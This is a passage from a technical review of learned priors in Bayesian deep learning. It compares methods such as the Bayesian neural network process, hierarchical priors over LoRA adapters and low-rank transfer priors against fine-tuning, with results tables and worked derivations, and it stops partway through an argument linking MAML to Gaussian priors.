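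Lacoste and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 training tasks. Each task's curve was a sum of two sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, one with twice the frequency of the other. The model saw between 4 and 50 noisy points per task, all from a limited stretch of the curve. After eight points from a new task, it had mostly identified the curve and could extend it well beyond the observed stretch. Removing the KL term and using a single code per task gave consistently larger errors. This version was ten times worse on average by log likelihood, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

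The results on photographs are less informative about the prior. In a standard test, each task had five classes with five labelled images of each. The plain deep prior reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for prototypical networks, which average the features of each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Lacoste and colleagues then combined the two methods and reached 74.5%, the best result at the time. But when they added the components one by one, a deeper network raised accuracy from 68.6% to 72.4%, while the KL term raised it only from 73.9% to 74.5%, a gain about the size of the margin of error. They also had to multiply the KL term by about 0.1 to get the best results.

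The task code helped more when the tasks were of different kinds. In a collection of synthetic characters, some tasks were to recognise the character and others to recognise the font. A single prototypical network reached 76.8% on the mixture, and the full method reached 83.5%. Two separate networks, one for each kind of task, averaged 88.3%, so the code recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by mixing the tasks.

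Even a short code can have a complicated posterior. Lacoste and colleagues reduced the problem to fitting one sine wave, with unknown frequency and phase, to two observed points. Depending on the points, the exact posterior had between a few and several dozen peaks, most of which corresponded to different curves. Their approximation, a normalising flow, rarely captured more than two peaks.

### Computing each task's posterior afresh

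*Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Ravi and Beatson, 2019) keeps an explicit Gaussian prior over the weights but no longer stores a posterior for each task. For each task it reaches in training, the method starts the approximate posterior q at the current prior and takes a few gradient steps on that task's variational loss. It then uses the resulting q to update the prior and discards q, so memory no longer grows with the number of tasks.

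This is a form of amortised inference, because all the tasks share one procedure for turning a dataset into an approximate posterior. That procedure takes only a few gradient steps, so the learned prior depends on what those steps can achieve. A prior far from a task's best weights will look poor even if many more steps would have reached them.

### The Bayesian neural network process

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) replaces the gradient steps with a single layer-by-layer pass through the network. Its model, the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP), is a neural process, a type of model that learns from many datasets how to predict from a new one. Unlike most neural processes, the BNNP has an explicit prior, which is a Gaussian distribution over its weights.

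The calculation relies on the fact that Bayes' rule is easy for a single linear layer. If the layer's inputs and desired outputs are known and the noise is Gaussian, a Gaussian prior gives a Gaussian posterior with an exact formula. For the output layer, the labels supply the desired outputs. Hidden layers have no labels, so the BNNP invents some:

1. A small inference network takes one labelled example (x, y) and outputs a target value and a noise level for every unit in the layer. Rochussen and Fortuin call these targets pseudo-observations.
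2. The exact formula combines the pseudo-observations from all the examples with the layer's prior to give a posterior over the layer's weights.
3. The method draws weights from this posterior, passes the examples through the layer, and uses the results as the inputs to the next layer.

Let μ and Σ be the prior mean and covariance of the weights that feed into one unit. Let the matrix Φ hold the incoming activations, with one row per example, let y be the list of pseudo-observations, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of their inverse noise variances. The posterior covariance S and mean m are

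S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΛΦ

m = S (Σ⁻¹μ + ΦᵀΛy)

Suppose a unit has one incoming weight, whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Two examples have activations 1 and 2 and pseudo-observations 0.5 and 1.4. If both noise variances are 0.1, the weight's posterior mean is (5 + 28)/(1 + 10 + 40) = 0.65. If the inference network raises the second noise variance to 10, the mean falls to (5 + 0.28)/(1 + 10 + 0.4) = 0.46. The inference network can therefore control how much each example counts in each layer by setting the noise levels.

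Each layer's posterior depends on the weights drawn for the layers before it, so the full posterior includes dependence between layers. The prior is simpler, with correlations only among weights that feed into the same unit.

The BNNP can process a large dataset in batches, using the posterior after one batch as the prior for the next. The updating identity holds exactly for a single layer, so the result is the same as processing all the examples together. The BNNP must still keep the old data, because new examples change the weights drawn for the early layers, and recomputing the later layers' posteriors then requires the old examples. To handle new examples without this recomputation, Rochussen and Fortuin update only the last layer, an approximation that worsens as networks get deeper.

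### A two-part objective

To train the BNNP, Rochussen and Fortuin split each training task into a context set D_c, from which the model computes the posterior, and a target set with inputs X_t and labels Y_t. For each task they maximise

log q(Y_t|D_c, X_t) + ELBO(D_c)

The first term measures how well the posterior from the context set predicts the target labels. The second is the evidence lower bound on the context set, which is higher when the approximate posterior is accurate and the observed data are probable under the prior. Gradient descent adjusts the inference networks and the prior parameters together. There is no hyperprior, so the result is again a point estimate of α.

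In theory, training on the lower bound alone might be enough with unlimited tasks and a flexible enough model. In practice, it often left the model stuck with predictions like those of the standard prior from which training began. Training on the predictive term alone led to priors that described the data badly, or to numerical failures. Rochussen and Fortuin suspect that each objective has its own poor local optima, and that adding the two objectives together removes many of them.

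Because the prior and the inference networks have separate parameters, one can also fix part of the prior at standard values, with mean zero and a variance that depends on the layer's width, and learn only the rest. Other neural processes don't allow this because the same parameters encode the prior and carry out the inference. Rochussen and Fortuin make the priors on the early layers trainable first, so a BNNP with half its prior trainable has learned priors near the input and standard ones near the output.

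### Accuracy of the approximate posterior

Rochussen and Fortuin measured the approximation error on a dataset they generated themselves. They drew a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units from a known prior and used it to generate the data. They then estimated log p(D) from ten million draws from the prior, which is feasible only because the data came from that prior. A method's error is the gap between log p(D) and the method's lower bound on it.

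A BNNP trained on 50,000 similar datasets came close to the true posterior. Every method did worse when its assumed noise level was smaller, but the Gaussian approximations worsened most. Choosing the noise level by their lower bounds would therefore favour values above the true value of 0.1.

A Gaussian with a full covariance over all the weights also did very poorly, although it can represent dependence between layers. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that the BNNP avoids the problem of shuffled units. Once the layer's inputs and pseudo-observations are fixed, each unit has a definite role, so only one of the many equivalent peaks remains.

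### Whether learned priors resemble the data

Rochussen and Fortuin next tested whether a Gaussian prior over weights can describe recognisable kinds of function. They trained BNNPs, whose networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, on 100,000 datasets each of sawtooth waves, step functions that jump between −1 and +1, and simulated electrocardiogram (ECG) traces with a single heartbeat at a random time. They drew weights from each learned prior, without conditioning on any data, and plotted the resulting functions.

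They describe the samples as almost indistinguishable from the real functions, but they judged this by eye and did not measure similarity numerically. The step functions also required a suitable activation function, and multiplying parts of the objective by 0.1 made the samples look slightly better. Even so, the result is informative, because a standard prior produces nothing like a heartbeat. A version with attention layers in its inference networks, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits with each image as a separate task, produced many recognisable digits.

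### Six inference methods under two priors

A learned prior could make the choice of inference method unimportant, if a good enough prior left little for the new data to settle. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this in four settings: smooth random functions, step functions, sawtooth waves and rainfall. In each, they trained a BNNP to obtain a prior, then ran six inference methods on 16 test datasets, once with a standard prior and once with the learned one. The methods were

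- SWAG
- diagonal variational inference
- a variational method that learns pseudo-observations separately for each dataset
- the BNNP's own inference, retrained on each dataset with the prior fixed
- Langevin Monte Carlo, a simpler relative of HMC
- HMC itself

For rainfall, versions that use small batches replaced the two Monte Carlo methods.

The rainfall data covered central Europe from 2010 to 2019 at 12-hour intervals. Each of the roughly 7,300 time points was a task with 3,500 grid points, and the network predicted rainfall from longitude, latitude and air temperature. The test datasets had no observations from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. Samples from the standard prior included negative rainfall and followed the temperature pattern of the Alps too closely, while samples from the learned prior had no negative values and had large dry areas, as real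 weather maps do.

The learned prior improved predictions in almost every combination of setting and method, by both mean absolute error and log probability. But the methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, and Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that good inference is still needed even with a good prior.

This conclusion makes sense because the prior determines what is plausible before the new data arrive, and a poor approximation to the posterior can still combine the prior badly with those data. However, the priors were learned together with the BNNP's approximate posterior, so they may suit that method better than others. The HMC runs also kept only 90 samples per synthetic dataset and 60 for rainfall, so some of the variation may come from imperfect sampling.

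### Learning only part of the prior

Training on 100,000 tasks is possible when a computer can generate them. Rochussen and Fortuin also tried two problems with very few tasks:

| | Abalone | Bone marrow cells |
|---|---|---|
| To predict | Number of shell rings, a sign of age | How far a mouse cell has specialised |
| Inputs | 7 measurements | 100 features summarising 3,451 genes |
| Training tasks | 2 (males and females) | 10 cell clusters of 9 to 373 cells |
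| Test task | Infants, with about 340 labelled | Another cluster, with about 66 labelled |
| Best share of the prior to train | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In both problems, a BNNP with a partly trainable prior did better than one with a fully trainable prior. It also did better than three other neural processes and two Bayesian neural networks that used a standard prior and were not given the training tasks. On the abalone data, the fully trainable models clearly overfitted, as one would expect, because two tasks provide only one difference from which to estimate how much tasks vary.

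The shares of 0.8 and 0.5 are less useful as guidance. Each problem had only one test task, and the comparison showed performance on that task for the whole range of shares. Someone with a new problem would have to choose a share without seeing performance on the test task. The obvious way to do that is to hold out some training tasks, which are scarce here. Still, the experiment shows that an intermediate share can work better than either extreme.

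### The cost of width

For each unit in a layer, the BNNP has to invert a matrix with as many rows as the unit has inputs. When layers are equally wide, the time grows with the fourth power of the width, so a layer of 1,024 units would take about 65,000 times as long as a layer of 64. The prior also grows quickly with width. For a layer of 64 units with 64 inputs each, it takes about 137,000 numbers to describe the means and covariances of 4,096 weights.

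Rochussen and Fortuin present the BNNP mainly as a research tool for studying Bayesian neural networks, and as a practical tool when there are few datasets. Their largest networks had 96 units per layer. The rainfall prior alone took about 22 hours to train on a modern GPU.

### Linearised networks and mixtures of priors

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, avoid approximate posteriors altogether by simplifying the network. They had presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2022. Around a chosen setting of the weights w₀, they replace the network with its linear approximation, in which the output changes in proportion to w − w₀. Let the matrix J contain the slope of every output with respect to every weight. If the correction w − w₀ has a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ, then the labels of a whole dataset have the distribution

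N(Jμ, JΣJᵀ + σ²I)

where σ² is the noise variance. Integrating over the weights is now exact, so training can choose w₀, μ and Σ by maximising the probability of the training datasets directly, without a lower bound. The matrix to invert has one row for each observed output, so five observations of a single quantity need only a 5 × 5 inverse, however many weights the network has.

The covariance Σ must still be low-rank to be stored. Park and colleagues tried three options: an identity matrix with nothing to learn, learned variances along random directions, and learned variances along the directions that most affect predictions on the training tasks. The third was the most reliable. In small networks, learning the variances mattered more than keeping every direction, but in a deeper network random directions worked poorly because they discarded useful features.

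For tasks of several kinds, such as sine waves and straight lines, the method uses a mixture of Gaussians as the prior. Each component has its own mean and spread, but all share w₀ and the directions. Given a new task, the method picks the component under which the observed data are most probable and updates only that one.

With five observations, the method's mean squared error on new sine waves was 0.0026, compared with 0.0485 for the best of six alternatives. On a mixture of sines and lines, it was 0.0024, compared with 0.1253. Its advantage was less consistent on images. When predicting an object's orientation from five labelled images, it had an average error of 18.9 degrees, compared with 21.3 for the next best method, which used a learned similarity measure. With ten images, its error was 7.7 degrees and the other method's was 3.9. So far, the method handles only regression.

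Rochussen and Fortuin say their results suggest that a mixture of priors is unnecessary, because a single Gaussian over the weights gave two-valued step functions and ten kinds of digit. Both findings can be right, because the methods use different networks. In a linearised network, outputs are linear in the weights, so a Gaussian prior over the weights always gives a Gaussian distribution over outputs, which has one peak. In a nonlinear network, the same kind of prior can give a distribution over outputs with several peaks.

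The function f(x) = tanh(wx) shows how linearisation can change a prior over functions. If w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, then f(1) is above 0.9 or below −0.9 with probability 88%, so its distribution has two clear peaks, near +1 and −1. Linearised around w = 0, the function becomes wx. The distribution of its value at x = 1 has a single peak at 0, where the original function's value rarely falls, and only a mixture can restore the two peaks.

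So a mixture makes up for some of what linearisation removes. Rochussen and Fortuin did not compare the BNNP with and without a mixture, so whether one would also help a nonlinear network is an open question. Even for linearised networks, the mixture helped but was not essential. On sines and lines, Park and colleagues' method still beat MAML and a MAML variant designed for tasks of several kinds when it used a single Gaussian.

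### Priors over adapters in language models

None of these methods has been practical for networks with billions of weights. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) uses low-rank adapters to apply Ravi and Beatson's approach at that scale. One pair of adapter matrices gives the mean of the shared prior, and another gives its variances. Two more pairs do the same for the posterior of the current task. For a pretrained matrix W₀, the prior mean is W₀ + BA, where B and A are the first pair, and the logarithm of the prior variances is another low-rank product plus a constant.

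The KL term compares distributions over the full weight matrices, not over B and A, so it depends only on the products BA and avoids the symmetry problem with adapters. The method computes task posteriors afresh, so its memory use does not grow with the number of tasks. Peak memory was 7.6% higher than for ordinary adapters. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues note that a hierarchical method for adapters by Kim and Hospedales, also from 2025, needs more parameters for every additional task.

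The training set had 34 text classification tasks with 68,000 examples in total, and the test set had 15 other tasks. Every method took five gradient steps on each new task before being tested on it. The table gives the accuracy for two language models.

| Method | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Qwen2, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters, all tasks shuffled together | 71.6% | 66.3% |
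| Ordinary adapters, a few steps on each task in turn | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Hierarchical prior | 75.2% | 74.1% |

Reptile uses no prior. It trains on one task at a time and moves a shared starting point part of the way towards each result. The second row is the fairest comparison for the hierarchical model, because it uses the same order of training but no shared distribution. The hierarchical model improves on it by 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3 and 4.5 for Qwen2.

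The hierarchical prior lost most of its advantage over Reptile when the test tasks were of a different type from most of the training tasks. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, Llama 3 scored 82.2% with the hierarchical prior and 83.3% with Reptile. But the prior made the model more robust to damage. When Zhang and colleagues set 30% of the units in each layer to zero, accuracy on those questions fell to 79.0% with the prior, 74.3% with Reptile and 60.9% with ordinary adapters.

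Calibration improved but remained poor. On the 15 classification tasks, the average gap between Llama 3's confidence and its accuracy was 0.262, down from 0.318 with ordinary adapters.

The method works only if the KL terms count for almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues multiply them by a factor β, and the best value was 10⁻⁸:

| β | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, first group of tasks | 64.5% | 70.4% | 75.2% | 60.6% |

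β has to be small because the network has so many weights. Suppose a task moves each of a billion weights by a tenth of its prior standard deviation. The KL term is then 5 million, whereas 2,000 examples with an average loss of 0.7 contribute only 1,400. Setting β to 10⁻⁸ reduces the KL term to 0.05. Removing the term almost entirely also hurts performance, probably because the tasks affect the prior's parameters only through that term.

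But minimising this objective amounts to raising the likelihood to the power 10⁸, as if every example had occurred a hundred million times. The resulting distribution is far narrower than the Bayesian posterior under the same prior. The experiments therefore support learning a shared centre and a relative spread across tasks, but give little reason to trust the absolute size of that spread.

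## Does a learned prior beat starting from pretrained weights?

Two groups have compared a learned prior with ordinary fine-tuning on the same network and pretrained weights, and both found that the prior helps, but by different amounts. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported that it reduced the error rate by ten percentage points, from 36.8% to 26.8%. Harvey and colleagues retuned every method in 2024 and found a gain of 2.6 points.

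| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | 2022 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Prior centred on the pretrained weights, equal spread | not reported | 81.9% |
| Prior with the learned low-rank covariance | 73.2% | 83.5% |

Fine-tuning improved by 17.7 points in the second study and the learned prior by only 10.3, so most of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline. In 2023, Kaplun and colleagues, who had no stake in the dispute, also reached about 80% by fine-tuning the same architecture, though they started from weights pretrained with labels.

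The ten-point gain was also unusual within the original study. With 1,000 labels, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found gains of 4.4 points on CIFAR-100, 1.1 on cat and dog breeds and 0.5 on flowers.

### Five datasets, tuned separately

Harvey and colleagues tested whether the reported gains carried over to medical images. They used a ResNet-50 with the centre and covariance that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had released, both from self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet. For each dataset and training-set size, they drew three training sets at random. On each, they held out a fifth of the examples, tried every combination of settings on a grid, kept the one with the lowest loss on the held-out examples, and retrained on the full training set.

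The hyperparameter search covered 24 combinations each for fine-tuning and the equal-spread prior, from four learning rates and six strengths of weight decay. For the low-rank prior it also covered ten values of λ, making 240 combinations, so any advantage from the larger search went to the learned prior.

The table gives averages over the three training sets, and all scores are percentages. They measure accuracy except on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs. For HAM10000, the score is the chance that the network ranks a random image of a class above a random image from outside it, averaged over the classes.

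| New task | Labels | Fine-tuning | Centre, equal spread | Centre, low-rank covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 100 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| | 1,000 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| | 50,000 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 102 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| | 510 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| | 1,020 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Pets (37 classes) | 37 | 17.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| | 370 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
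| | 3,441 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Aircraft (100 classes) | 500 | 22.5 | 25.9 | 24.5 |
| | 1,000 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| | 5,000 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| HAM10000 (4 classes) | 100 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| | 1,000 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

The large gain was on Aircraft with 1,000 labels, where both priors beat fine-tuning by more than ten points. The equal-spread prior did slightly better than the low-rank one, so the gain came from the prior's centre, not from the learned covariance. With 5,000 labels the gain disappeared, and the low-rank prior scored 1.5 points below fine-tuning.

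The priors fall furthest behind fine-tuning on Flowers and Pets with one label per class. On Pets, both scored about ten points lower. Tuning can't work properly with so few labels, because holding out an image for validation leaves its class with no training examples. The average test loss under both priors was 3.62, almost the same as the loss of a classifier that gives all 37 breeds equal probability (log 37 = 3.61). The search had apparently picked settings under which the network learned almost nothing. These results therefore reflect the difficulty of choosing a prior's strength without usable validation data more than the quality of the priors themselves, though someone with 37 labels would face the same difficulty.

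Most of the other differences are one or two percentage points, too small to judge easily from three training sets. On Flowers with 510 labels, the low-rank prior's accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 79.4% across runs. The CIFAR-10 result with 1,000 labels is firmer because the low-rank prior's worst run (83.3%) beat fine-tuning's best (82.8%).

### Possible causes of the disagreement

Harvey and colleagues found two errors in how the released code handled the learned prior. The first was in the scaling by λ, which should multiply the whole covariance. The code multiplied the joint directions by λ before squaring them, so their part of the covariance grew by a factor of λ² while the diagonal part grew by a factor of λ. At λ = 1,000, the variance from the joint directions was a million times larger instead of a thousand times larger. Harvey and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the directions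 by √λ.

The second error was a double prior. The code applied ordinary weight decay to all the weights, including those that already had the learned prior. For a single weight, the total penalty was

(w − μ)²/(2s²) + w²/(2σ²)

which is smallest at w = μσ²/(s² + σ²). If the two terms are equally strong, the prior's centre moves halfway from the pretrained value to zero. Harvey and colleagues removed the extra weight decay.

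These corrections may have helped the learned prior, but they cannot explain why fine-tuning improved by 17.7 points, because fine-tuning used neither piece of code. Harvey and colleagues' best guess is that fine-tuning improved because they tuned every method carefully. They could not confirm this, because the released code did not record which images the original experiments used or how the tuning was done. The two studies also differed in smaller ways, such as how they normalised the images and whether they flipped some of them vertically.

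The code also adds 0.1 to the prior variance of every weight, a step missing from the published description. Harvey and colleagues kept this step and noted that it matters a lot when λ is small. The added constant can then outweigh the learned variances, making the "low-rank" prior nearly the same as one with equal variance in every direction.

### Comparisons with the wrong baseline

Špendl and Pirc (2023), in *[Re] Easy Bayesian Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, tried to reproduce the original results on the flower dataset, using about 310 hours on one graphics card. According to their summary, they confirmed that a learned prior beats a non-learned one and that λ affects performance as the original study described. They could not reproduce the benefit of adding joint directions to the covariance, or the advantage of sampling over optimisation. They could not match the original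 accuracies because some settings were missing, and the original team did not answer their email.

Harvey and colleagues point out that the baseline in this comparison was a network trained from scratch. Beating it shows that transferring something from ImageNet helps, but fine-tuning does that too, so the result doesn't show that a learned prior is better than fine-tuning. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compares priors centred on weights from simulated chemistry data with standard uninformative priors, so it cannot show whether the prior adds anything to a pretrained starting point.

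### The centre without the learned spread

The equal-spread prior is much older than the low-rank one. Harvey and colleagues trace it to Chelba and Acero, who used it in 2006 to adapt a model that restores capital letters to text. The loss of their maximum entropy model has a single minimum once it includes a Gaussian penalty, so the starting point could not affect the result, and the prior was the only way to carry anything over. Harvey and colleagues also credit Li and colleagues, who proposed the equal-spread prior for image networks in 2018. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared their learned covariance with an equal spread only in a side experiment on CIFAR-100.

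A second comparison from the same group as the 2024 study used a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet's labels. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, reported these accuracies, again averaged over three training sets:

| New task | Labels | Fine-tuning | Centre, equal spread | Centre, low-rank covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
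| | 1,000 | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| | 50,000 | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Flowers | 510 | 86.4% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| | 1,020 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Pets | 370 | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| | 3,441 | 93.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Training runs in each search | | 24 | 144 | 240 |

On CIFAR-10 with few labels, the methods rank in the same order as before, and the gains are about the same size. On Flowers and Pets, the three methods perform almost equally. The comparison did not include Aircraft, so the only evidence for the one large gain is still three training sets from a single study.

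The unequal searches make the small gains harder to interpret. Both priors could use different penalties for the pretrained layers and the new output layer, whereas fine-tuning had to use the same weight decay for both. Some of the one- or two-point advantage on CIFAR-10 could come from the separate penalties. The larger searches also take a lot of computation. With 50,000 labels, each run took 37 minutes, so the full search took about 15 hours for fine-tuning, 88 for the equal-spread prior and 148 for the low-rank one.

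Harvey and colleagues mainly wanted to eliminate this search, so their method learns λ during training. It maximises a version of the evidence lower bound in which the likelihood term is multiplied by D/N, where D is the number of weights and N the number of examples. Only the learning rate still needs separate runs, so each prior gets four. With this small, equal budget, the learned covariance added almost nothing. The low-rank prior was 0.7 points ahead of the equal-spread prior on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, and the two were within 0.1 points in the other seven settings. These runs are not a fair test of fine-tuning, because the method works badly with it. On Pets with 370 labels, the method lowered fine-tuning's accuracy from 87.6% to 83.2%.

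The pretraining method and the architecture mattered more than the prior. With 370 labels on Pets, the low-rank prior reached 87.9% with supervised pretraining and 58.3% with self-supervised pretraining. This may be because ImageNet's labels already distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds. But the supervised prior was ahead in all eight settings, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found the self-supervised prior better in all 23 of theirs. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the equal-spread prior, two newer networks reached about 94%, compared with 88.7% for the ResNet-50. Nobody in this dispute has tested the low-rank prior on those newer networks.

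Results differ between papers even when the method is nominally the same. The self-supervised low-rank prior reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels in the 2024 study and 78.4% in the 2025 study, although the same three people wrote both. That five-point difference is larger than most of the gains in dispute.

In 2024, Harvey and colleagues recommended fine-tuning or the equal-spread prior for optimisation without sampling, because both are simple and perform well. They suggested the low-rank prior for people with small datasets who want another couple of percentage points. The later results give no reason to change that advice.

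### Whether the prior aligns the losses

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that a learned prior helps by reshaping the training loss so that its minimum lies closer to the minimum of the loss on unseen data. With few examples, the two minima can otherwise lie far apart. They illustrate this with an idealised drawing, and their evidence is the indirect test of the prior's widest directions.

Harvey and colleagues tested directly whether learned priors improve alignment, using CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels. They drew a straight line from the weights each method found to the weights found with all 50,000 labels. They computed the training and test loss along each line, then measured the distance from the method's weights to the point with the lowest test loss. If learned priors improve alignment, this distance should be shorter for them. It was shorter for one of the three training sets, about the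 same for another and longer for the third.

A line is a tiny part of a space with 23 million dimensions, so this does not refute the hypothesis. But the low-rank prior was more accurate than fine-tuning on all three training sets, including the one where its alignment was worse. Either this distance is a poor measure of alignment, or the accuracy gain has another cause.

### Sampling and ensembles

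The results above use a single setting of the weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got their best results by sampling ten settings from the posterior, which gave an error of 21.6% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels. An ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks, which takes as much computation per prediction, had an error of 32.3%. They attribute the ensemble's higher error to its networks all starting from the same weights, so that they end up in the same region of weight space and make predictions that are too similar.

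But the ensemble consisted of fine-tuned networks, which Harvey and colleagues later improved greatly by retuning. A single retuned network had an error of 19.1%, lower than that of the ten samples. With 100 labels, the retuned network and sampling were nearly equal, at 43.8% and 43.1%. With 10,000 labels, the retuned network had a lower error, 6.6% against 7.8%.

The comparison is also unfair to the sampler, because nobody retuned it. Sampling may still improve on a well-tuned single network, as averaging usually does. A fairer experiment would compare a retuned sampler using the learned prior with an ensemble of retuned networks, but Harvey and colleagues left that to future work. They estimated that sampling takes five to ten times as much training computation as fine-tuning, or more, and warned that debugging it takes expertise. An ensemble of ten networks also requires ten training runs,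 but it needs no new software.

They also did not test source tasks closer to the new task. All their priors came from ImageNet, which has little in common with images of skin lesions. A prior from another collection of medical images might help more.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that sampling with the learned prior gave the best calibration of the methods they compared, and that fine-tuned networks were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-10, even sampling with a generic prior had a lower test loss than fine-tuning, although it was often less accurate.

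The retuned results are less clear. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the average test loss was 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.68 for the equal-spread prior and 0.58 for the low-rank prior. On Pets with 3,441 labels, the low-rank prior had a lower loss than fine-tuning (0.52 against 0.59) at almost the same accuracy, which suggests its confidence was better calibrated. But on HAM10000 with 100 labels, the low-rank prior had a higher loss than fine-tuning (1.35 against 1.16). If the test images have the same mix of classes as the full training set, both are worse than the loss of about 1.0 from ignoring the image and always predicting the class frequencies. Both networks ranked the lesions fairly well, but their probabilities were too inaccurate to be useful to a doctor.

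### Language models

The comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 do not settle the question for language models, partly because the usual way of fine-tuning them already includes part of the prior. Weight decay on a low-rank adapter pulls its correction towards zero, which pulls the adapted matrix towards its pretrained value. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) describes fine-tuning in general as using a Gaussian prior with equal spread around the pretrained weights, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the corresponding squared penalty explicitly. Studies still need to test whether a learned spread works better than an equal one.

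Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, tested how a prior centred on the pretrained model affects calibration. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights, on four text classification tasks. They fine-tuned the LoRA adapters as usual, fitted a Laplace approximation around the result, and averaged predictions over the posterior. The prior had equal spread across the weights, and they set its strength from the new task's labelled examples before fine-tuning. They therefore used the labels twice, but the first use set only one number.

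Averaging left the accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the test loss in all 46 runs. Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy for overconfidence. It divides the network's outputs by one number chosen on held-out examples and does not change which class the network picks. The table gives the test loss averaged over the four tasks.

| | 64 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights alone | 0.81 | 0.65 |
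| Fine-tuned weights with temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Averaging over the posterior | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With 1,024 labels, temperature scaling was enough without a posterior. With 64 labels, only 13 were available for choosing the temperature. Temperature scaling still worked well on two tasks, but it raised the loss from 0.94 to 1.30 on one set of film reviews. The learned prior needs no held-out labels, so its advantage is clearest when there are very few labels.

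Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also used the prior during fine-tuning instead of only afterwards. Calibration improved, but accuracy fell on the smallest training sets because the prior kept the adapters too close to the pretrained model. With about a thousand labels or more, accuracy hardly changed.

The closest evidence on learned spreads comes from the hierarchical prior of Zhang and colleagues, which beat ordinary adapters on two models. But each new task got only five gradient steps, so the result does not show what happens with longer fine-tuning. In their 2025 experiments, Harvey and colleagues tested only the equal-spread prior on a language model. Two ways of tuning that prior gave accuracies of 85.1% and 87.8% with 400 labelled news articles.

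Building a low-rank prior is also much harder for a large language model than for a ResNet-50. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* rejects the approach for models that someone else has already pretrained, arguing that the prior would have to come from pretraining. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did start from finished weights, but still needed the pretraining data and about 30 passes through it, whereas an equal-spread prior needs only the published weights. Language models often see most of their training text only once, so 30 passes would take many times the computation of the original training.

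## Is meta-learning a way of learning a prior?

Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks so it can learn a further task quickly. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML carries over only a set of starting weights. These are an initialisation rather than a prior, because they don't change the new task's loss. However, Grant, Finn and colleagues argued in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) that MAML estimates the prior of a hierarchical model. Their argument depends on training stopping early.

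### The inner and outer loops

MAML's inner loop learns one task, and its outer loop improves the starting weights θ. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a training task and split its examples into a training set and a test set.
2. Starting from θ, take one or a few gradient steps on the training set. A single step of size η gives w′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ).
3. Compute the loss of w′ on the test set.
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that reduces this test loss, then discard w′.

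The outer loop therefore scores θ by the loss after adaptation, and the loss at θ itself can be high. Because the adapted weights w′ depend on θ, the outer gradient must pass back through the inner steps. If a network has one weight and the task's loss is ½h(w − m)², where m is the best value and h the curvature, one inner step with step size η moves the weight from θ to θ + ηh(m − θ). Raising θ by 1 then raises w′ by 1 − ηh, which is 0.75 when h = 5 and η = 0.05. In a full network, this factor becomes a matrix involving second derivatives, and MAML has to keep every inner step in memory. Reptile, which Zhang and colleagues compared with their hierarchical prior, avoids this because it uses only the final weights from each task.

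### A few steps act like a Gaussian prior

Each inner step multiplies the distance between the weight and m by 1 − ηh. After k steps, the fraction r = (1 − ηh)ᵏ of the original distance remains, so the weight is at

w = (1 − r)m + rθ

Now compare this with a MAP estimate. With the same loss and a Gaussian prior that has centre θ and precision p (the inverse of its variance), the minimum lies at

w = (hm + pθ)/(h + p)

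The two agree if p/(h + p) = r, which gives

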